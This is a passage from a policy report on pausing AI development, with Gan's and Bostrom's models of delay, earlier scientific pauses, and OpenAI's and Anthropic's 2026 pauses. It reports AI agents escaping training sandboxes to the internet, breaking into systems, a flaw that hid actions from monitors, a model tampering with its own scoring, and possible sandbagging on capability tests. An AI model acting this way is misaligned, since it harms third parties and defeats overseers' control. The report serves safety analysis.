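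A smaller experiment came closer to what companies would need. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its search, and the score covers only the ten failures, so the two models could differ widely in other ways.

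Under a cap, researchers could still study the models that existed when it began. The models of 2026 already deceive, exploit tests and, as OpenAI found in July, break into other companies' systems, so there is plenty to study. Researchers could eventually need a stronger model to learn more, which is one reason people disagree about when in AI development a pause should happen.

### Whether developers would use the results

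There is little direct evidence about adoption. Anthropic's experiment used an early version of Opus 4.8 and does not show that the company put the agents' method into a product. The method would at least be easy to adopt, since it needs few training examples and had to pass checks for unwanted side effects, such as refusing harmless requests. OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring after the July attack, which suggests that companies adopt safety measures when a failure has embarrassed them. Companies would be much less willing to accept a measure that made a model noticeably slower or less useful, especially if they expected rivals to do without it.

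### Gan's model of safety research

Amodei has argued that slower progress could give alignment research and testing another year or two. How much safety that time would add depends on how productive the research is. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around this question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, an AI company divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

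Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger from every later model:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both. The stock grows according to the share of computing, s, that the company spends on safety:

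growth of S per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

When the company uses the usual 5% of its computing for safety, the bracket equals 1, and a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Using all of its computing for safety, 20 times as much, raises the bracket only to 2.74, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns.

Gan then asks how long it would take to bring the final model below a permitted level of danger:

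1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days.
2. The permitted ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. The final model's danger is about 57 times higher.
3. Reducing it 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57. In terms of the stock, S has to reach 4.05.
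4. With all computing on safety, S grows by 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 0.69 / 0.236 = 2.9 months.
5. The total is 4.05 / 0.236, or about 17.2 months.

This is a minimum, because a company that spent all its computing on safety could never build the final model. Gan also sets a deadline of 30 months. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could catch up in about a year. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the model assumes, even 30 months of only safety research would not be enough, so no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

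### Learning first, then catching up

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models along the path it would otherwise have followed. The policy relies on growth in computing, which in the model doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year. The company can then carry out each stage of the original research exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing instead of half, and spend the other seven eighths on safety.

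Learn-then-replay meets the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69 times, the chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period is 8%. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2%, compared with 75% for a company that goes at full speed.

Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years, because much of that value comes after the takeoff period. If regulators could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a shorter version would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then share its computing with customers. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, but the risk would be 8% instead of 2%.

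A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines whether the extra computing should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. But one leading company's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to things other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, at that share, taking the computing from capability research hurts customers less than taking it from them directly.

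Learn-then-replay temporarily halts capability research, and a compute cap could undermine it. If a cap stopped the company's computing from growing during the year of learning, the company could not repeat its old research path afterwards with a smaller share of its computing. Gan's formula for learning depends on the share of computing spent on safety, not the amount, so a cap that cut everything by the same proportion would not slow safety research in this model. This result is more favourable to caps than the case of AI-driven research in the earlier table. Gan also tested versions in which learning speeds up as computing grows.

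In the model, the benefit of extra time depends heavily on whether safety results carry over to later AI models. Suppose a company pauses capability research for a year at the start, moves the freed computing to safety and then repeats its original path. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if all the safety knowledge stays useful, but only to about 31% if half of it is lost by the end of the takeoff period. Gan also finds that extra time can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Holding capability research to a small share of computing, so that the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18, would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with each dangerous AI model for longer.

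### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These inputs, including the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% risk and the one year that a rival would need to catch up, are the group's judgements, not measurements. Gan derived the assumed productivity of safety research from another of the group's judgements, that strict outside review of companies' safety cases would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that review as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive research would have to be to give the same result. A different reading of that judgement would change the figure of 2.9 months per halving.

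Others put the danger much lower. The forecasting team Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10%. If Gan lowers the full-speed risk and the ceiling by the same proportion, the required productivity stays the same, but each policy would leave less risk. With a takeoff period of 36 months, the policy works at 0.59 times the assumed productivity instead of 0.69, but customers lose 43% of the five-year value instead of 13%.

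Gan states that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Amodei thinks today's models have made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he gives no figure that a regulator could use. Anthropic's experiment doesn't provide one either. Its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception in at most two days. If the tests measured danger, that would amount to halving it 2.7 times, which takes eight months at Gan's fastest rate. But the two figures measure different things, since a small model lying less often on tests may not indicate whether people would lose control of a far more capable one.

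## Whether delay is worth more early or late

In Gan's learn-then-replay policy, the company spends its extra year at the start of the takeoff period, while its models are still fairly weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would move quickly at first and save any pause for the end, when the decisive system exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Their disagreement matters for compute caps because a fixed cap adds more months at some stages of AI development than at others.

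### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

Step hazard comes once with each advance, however long the advance took. State hazard builds up each month a model is in use. Suppose a company builds three models and uses each for six months at full speed or twelve months at half speed. The hazard figures in the table are invented.

| Model | Danger of the step to it | Danger per month in use | Total at full speed | Total at half speed |
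|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Medium | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| All three | 0.14 | | 0.512 | 0.884 |

Slowing down doubles the state hazard from 0.372 to 0.744 because people live with each model for twice as long. The step hazard stays at 0.14 because the company still takes the same three steps. The total hazard, H, therefore rises from 0.512 to 0.884. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so it rises from 40% to 59%.

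The timing of a delay also matters. Six more months with the weak model would raise the risk from 40% to 41%, but six more with the strong model would raise it to 56%. If people learn nothing about safety in the meantime, a late delay therefore adds much more risk than an early one. Delaying late makes sense only if people learn much more from strong models.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

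Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence for their own sakes, a "person-affecting" standpoint that gives no weight to people who may never be born. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful launch would prevent most such deaths. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. On these figures, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching, unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97%.

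People can also wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if they launch today and r the yearly rate at which safety work lowers it. Let m0 = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

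| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety work is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, they usually gain too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Other assumptions can change the results a great deal. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

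The death rate in the formula probably makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are far from old age. At 0.8%, people who remove 10% of the risk each year should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. The true threshold lies between the two, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

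The choice of whose interests to count matters even more. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and future generations count. His new model leaves out future generations. Even among people alive today, those who are old or seriously ill have the most to lose from a delay.

In the earlier example, a freeze on training compute added 4.5 years to a five-year wait. About 280 million people would die during those extra years, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the same delay would cut a 50% risk of everyone dying to 31%. With eight billion people alive, that saves about 1.5 billion lives on average. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay saves only about 150 million lives, fewer than the 280 million people who would die during it.

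### Why the best pause comes late in Bostrom's model

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it, change it and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes that progress is rapid when AGI first arrives, then slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

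| Stage | Length | Share of the remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No end | 2% |

Researchers remove 48% of the risk in the first 1.3 years with AGI, but only 6 to 13% in a period of the same length before it arrives. If AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best pause after AGI arrives at 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%.

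Because safety work is less productive before AGI exists, shortening that stage can be worthwhile. If the risk today is 50%, AGI is ten years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is still 8.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he does not think his analysis is enough to support a particular policy.

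The figures of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because they mark the ends of the first two stages with AGI. He chose the lengths of those stages and the rates of progress in them, so the short late pause largely follows from his assumptions. Researchers would probably learn faster from the real system, but nobody has measured how much faster. They might also learn less than he assumes if the system could deceive them.

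### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several depend on when it comes or how long it lasts:

- It comes too early. People decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.
- It lasts longer than planned and becomes a permanent ban.
- People live for longer with the dangers of existing AI, and with other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
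- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

Other risks of delay depend on how governments carry it out. Rules may add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work may move to less careful developers, or to the military if it is exempt. A pause could cause a recession, and the government could later misuse the powers it needed to enforce the pause.

Most of these objections apply to a cap that starts years before AGI and has no end date. A company that pauses by itself shortly before AGI avoids many of them, since the pause needs no new enforcement agency and cannot easily become permanent. But the company can pause without falling behind its rivals only while it is ahead of them.

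### Gan's case for pausing early

Gan's model includes a formula for what a month of delay is worth if the company afterwards continues along the same path:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of the current model. At the start of the takeoff period, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9 of 18, because by then the current model is dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. Three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario comes in the last three months, so a company that waits for clear danger before it pauses will probably pause too late.

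Researchers may learn more from strong models, so Gan also modelled safety research becoming three times as productive over the takeoff period. The best time for a 12-month pause was still the very start. It moved to month 9.2 only when Gan also assumed that half of the early knowledge would be useless by the end. In that case, which favoured waiting the most, the later pause cut the risk by 47.9 percentage points, only slightly more than the 44.8 for an immediate one.

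Bostrom gets a different answer partly because he assumes a much larger jump in productivity. Moving from a 5% to a 70% yearly reduction in risk makes research about 23 times as fast, although the faster pace lasts less than four months. Someone who expects a jump of that size should value late months more than Gan does.

An early pause can help even if nobody learns anything. Gan finds that if a company stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, then resumes it with half its computing, the pause adds only 0.028 of danger, because the first model is fairly safe, and avoids 0.201 later. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. The later the pause begins, the more dangerous the model the company has to live with during it. A pause that begins at month 12.8 adds as much danger as it avoids,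 and a later one raises the risk.

The company's computing grows fourfold during the pause, so its research then runs twice as fast as at the same point on the original path. It therefore spends less time with each of the dangerous later models. Under Gan's equations, the rest of the takeoff period takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months.

This result depends on two assumptions that may be wrong. The main version of the model leaves out any danger after the final AI model arrives, so hurrying through the last stages looks safer than it would if that AI model stayed dangerous. It also assumes each step is equally dangerous at any speed, but a company that moves faster may test less and have less time to notice mistakes. If the danger of a step rose in proportion to speed, the faster advance would add about 0.29 to the total, which is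 more than the pause saves. The same pause would then raise the probability of catastrophe to nearly 78%.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing that builds up during a pause and allows a fast jump afterwards. It reduces the danger in Gan's early pause, but many opponents of pauses expect it to increase the danger. If computing would otherwise grow fivefold a year and companies keep building data centres, a two-year freeze ends with 25 times as much computing as it allowed. Companies could then train much larger models within months. They might also gain suddenly from algorithms that work well only at large scale, which they could not fully use under the freeze.

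The overhang could be smaller, because companies have less reason to buy chips they may not use. But a cap on the speed of each system, as in Aguirre's plan, would still let a company buy many clusters, serve customers from them separately, and connect them as soon as the cap ended. Such a cap may therefore leave more computing ready to use when it ends than a ban on building data centres would.

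Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually. An increase of 14% a month would let computing resume its old growth of fivefold a year from the level where it stopped. But companies would still own the unused capacity and would press for a faster increase. The risk of a jump is greatest if an agreement collapses, because nobody would then control how fast the cap rises. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, warns of this in *How to pace the US frontier*, calling the unused computing "dry tinder".

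### Slowing down late or starting sooner

The AI Futures Project wants AI to advance slowly late in its development, because it expects the danger of going too fast to be greatest then and the smarter AI systems to be most useful for work on alignment and governance. One of its own proposals would require companies to spend fixed minimum shares of their computing on customers and safety research. The project sees a drawback in this rule, which is that most of the extra time would come while AI is still fairly weak.

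Another of its proposals would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the fixed shares, this would allow faster progress at low capability and slow it more at high capability. It would also have a larger effect if AI were advancing quickly. But the extra time would come when models are most dangerous to have around. In Gan's model, a 21-month lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

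Even so, the group does not advise governments to wait until the end. A government that plans to act later may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the chosen level until it has already passed it. Early limits also give officials practice. The group is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong limits would help today, but all of them want the government to start testing moderate ones.

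There is also an argument for letting rapid progress begin sooner, while the world has less computing to put into it, because the same progress could then be spread over more time. In Gan's early-pause example, the rapid phase lasts 18 months if it starts at once but only 11.2 months if computing grows for a year first. The extra time could matter because human judgement and institutions would not speed up to match the technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the historical pace, they calculate, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

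If rapid progress started earlier, people would have less time to prepare for it. An earlier start makes sense only if the extra months during rapid progress are worth more than the months lost beforehand. It would also fail if better algorithms drove the acceleration, because having fewer chips would then do little to slow it.

### Where a fixed cap adds its months

Gan's equations allow a rough comparison of caps. At full speed, AI takes 15.1 months to cover the lower half of the takeoff period's capability range and 2.9 months to cover the upper half. The table shows how much time each cap on computing for capability research would add. "Starting level" means the amount of computing the company used for this research when the takeoff period began.

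| Limit on computing for capability research | Months added in the lower half | Months added in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% of the company's growing total, instead of 50% | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed at the starting level | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Fixed at twice the starting level | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Fixed at four times the starting level | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| None in the lower half, then a quarter of the starting level | 0 | 12.3 |

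A fixed cap adds more late months than a fixed share does, because it holds back more computing every month. But a cap at the starting level still adds two thirds of its delay in the lower half. A higher cap shifts more of the delay to the upper half, but the total delay shrinks quickly, to about a month at four times the starting level.

Tightening the cap at a set capability can put the whole delay near the end, as in the last row of the table. This is roughly what the AI Futures Project wants, but it has serious drawbacks. The company would have to cut its research computing to about a twenty-third of the previous day's level. Unless it moved the freed chips to customers or safety research, they would sit idle and create a very large overhang. If safety research achieved nothing, having the strongest models for 15 months instead of three would raise the probability of catastrophe from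 75% to about 97%.

Late tightening therefore does better only if researchers learn much faster from strong models, or if early knowledge soon becomes useless. If early knowledge stays useful, as in Gan's main scenario, the months in the lower half are worth more. A fixed cap is then closer to the right schedule than one that tightens late, if companies use those months for safety research.

Tightening also depends on someone noticing in time that AI has reached the set level. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments test companies' internal models and adjust the limits to the results. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. At full speed, AI would pass through the upper half of the range in under three months, so a regulator could not wait for the test results before starting to draft a new limit. The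 law would have to set the lower limits in advance and bring them into force automatically. A moderate fixed cap from the start would make this easier by slowing AI's passage through the upper half, and it would preserve some of the delay if the tests failed.

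## What was done with the time in earlier pauses

The early months of a delay are useful only if someone does safety work during them. The closest evidence on whether anyone would do that work comes from times when people paused a dangerous activity or had advance warning of a danger.

A pause goes by whether or not anyone works during it. Time counts as used here if people did something with it that made them safer afterwards. Five questions help to separate time used from time that merely passed:

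1. Did someone name a task to finish during the pause?
2. Did anyone have the skills, money and authority to do it?
3. Was there a condition for ending the pause?
4. Did the restraint also bind rivals?
5. Did the result last?

Most of these have an answer while the pause is still under way. Whether the result lasted can take years to find out.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread, and he postponed the experiment.

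In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. In the same letter, the scientists proposed work to do during the pause. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write safety guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

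About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. In four days they sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level of risk to a level of protection. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Most experiments could then go ahead, while a few of the most dangerous would have to wait. For most researchers the halt had lasted seven months.

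Turning this agreement into detailed rules took another 16 months. Critics thought a draft from the summer of 1975 was laxer than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar, and the NIH committee tightened it that December. The NIH's director held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines in June. Meanwhile, Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama spent well over a year breeding a suitably weak strain of *E. coli*.

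Biologists used this time better than governments or companies used the later pauses, probably in large part because of their incentives. The people who had stopped work were the ones who understood the risks, and they could not resume the deferred experiments until they had agreed on precautions. The halt was voluntary, but scientists in other countries seem to have observed it too. The scientists also had little money at stake. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was not founded until April 1976.

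The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were much safer than people had feared, but revised guidelines are still in force and local committees still check experiments against them. The guidelines directly bind only institutions that take NIH money. The scientists at Asilomar left out deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes, so the pause did little to address either. Since the danger turned out to be small, the case doesn't show that rules written this way would have contained a large one.

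Like a compute cap, the moratorium allowed most work to continue. But biologists set its limits by kind of experiment, and they could loosen those limits by finishing the safety work. A fixed cap gives companies no such reason to finish safety work quickly. Aguirre's plan would give them one by allowing higher limits for developers who provide safety guarantees. But the guarantees would have to be close to mathematical proof, and companies may consider that out of reach and put their effort into lobbying for a higher cap.

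### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers hope to learn from them which natural strains could cause a pandemic, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

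In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or more easily transmitted through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed 10 of them to continue.

Officials set clear tasks here too. A federal advisory board on biosecurity had to recommend a policy, and the NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report ran to more than 1,000 pages. The board concluded in May 2016 that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

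The experts finished their assessment 19 months after the pause began, and the pause lasted another 19 months, most of which officials spent turning the assessment into a procedure. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services published its review framework that December, when the NIH lifted the pause. Some of that work was necessary, but nobody had set a date for finishing it, and a new president took office partway through.

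The framework required a department panel to review any proposal expected to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. In its first five years, the panel reviewed only a few projects, usually counted as three. Scientists may have stopped proposing such work, but critics suspected that the definition was too narrow and that the funding agencies, which chose what to send to the panel, sent too little. In 2023, the advisory board largely agreed with the critics and recommended that the policy cover more research. In May 2025, less than eight years after the first pause ended, much the same question led President Trump to order agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until there were new rules.

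The pause applied only to US federal money, so foreign and privately funded laboratories could carry on. A cap that only one country adopted would have the same gap. Officials enforcing the pause had to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, which scientists often dispute. An inspector enforcing a cap can measure FLOP/s, which is easier but a poorer guide to the danger.

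### February 2020

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency, then its highest level of alarm, on 30 January 2020. China had sealed off Wuhan a week earlier, and there were about 100 known cases in 18 other countries. By 11 March, when the organization first called the outbreak a pandemic, there were about 37,000 known cases outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness, which investigated the COVID-19 response at the request of the World Health Organization's member states, called February 2020 a "lost month". Its report, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), found that most governments had waited to see how the disease would develop instead of trying to contain it. The WHO had recommended measures but could not make any government carry them out.

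Some people did use the month. South Korean officials met test makers on 27 January and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. They could move this fast because the country had created an emergency approval procedure after a MERS outbreak in 2015. By early March, South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a test in early February that failed in many state laboratories. Until 29 February, regulators required other laboratories to get approval before using their own tests. The biotechnology company Moderna shipped the first doses of its vaccine for human trials on 24 February, about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

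This was a warning period, not a pause, because nothing held the virus back while people prepared. A cap would hold AI back, and the case numbers give a rough idea of how much that might matter. Known cases outside China doubled about every five days between the two announcements, though some of the growth came from better testing. At half that growth rate, there would have been about 1,900 cases on 11 March instead of 37,000.

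Slower spread would have helped anyone who was already using the time to prepare, such as a factory making masks. It would have helped much less in countries whose governments acted only once their own hospitals began to fill, because they would have reached that point later but probably no better prepared. Governments that wait for AI to do visible damage before they act would waste the months a cap gained them in the same way.

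### OpenAI's first halt

The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were far shorter. Most concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks in a software environment and a program rewards success. The models often run code and use tools while they practise, so a badly sealed environment can let them reach the internet.

OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. After the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each job before letting it restart.

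OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

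Another reason OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, was that early tests suggested it could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

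The work that followed was mostly engineering. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around any job that runs model-written code and rearranged its networks so that one break-in should not be enough to reach the internet. It removed shared services that agents might take over. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first so that it could restart before the rest.

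The largest run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It said that meeting the new requirements was its condition for restarting, but it wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them.

Some evidence suggests that the models had improved too, not only the barriers. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, went after those targets in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running research efforts, so the pause can explain only part of the improvement. OpenAI also designed the test around an attack it already knew about.

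### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions again and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded more broadly this time. It paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

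The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported in October that OpenAI had ended that pause and resumed training on the 1st. OpenAI had spent part of the time having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using both unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Staff then fixed these weaknesses and reported the software flaws to the programs' maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

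The many weaknesses show that the summer's work had left a lot undone. They also show that a short pause can be useful when there is a clear job and a quick way to test the result. OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors noticing, so the monitoring built in August may have held up better than the barriers.

Outsiders have only partly checked this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found during an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

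OpenAI also changed its rules. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no company should continue a leading reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. Training resumed three days later, when OpenAI had published initial guidelines but was still working on the full framework. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each new stage and was training its leading models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

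According to the same post, OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's safety standards. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in September. Of OpenAI's restraints, this is the clearest case of a safety result determining what happened to a product. The others mostly postponed work that then went ahead.

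It will take longer to learn whether these changes last. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That same week, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents involving a loss of control and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, though no court has yet tested these claims.

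The outside reviews also have limits. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

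### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic did its most thorough work before the summer's incidents. By the spring of 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded models for cheating, and others contained tasks that no model could solve honestly. In April, the company froze all changes to its main models' training environments for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One group of staff rebuilt the underlying system while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged over 10% of the environments, and each had to pass a new review before it could return to training.

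Around the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Some researchers also moved from training to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

This comes close to Asilomar in tying the restart to finished work. It may also have reduced a real danger. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of the bad environments to find out what effect they could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used a higher concentration of bad environments than an ordinary training run would, so it doesn't show how much harm they would have done in one.

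Even so, people spent the time only on problems they had thought of. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during hacking tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that its spring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It also found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments as false alarms.

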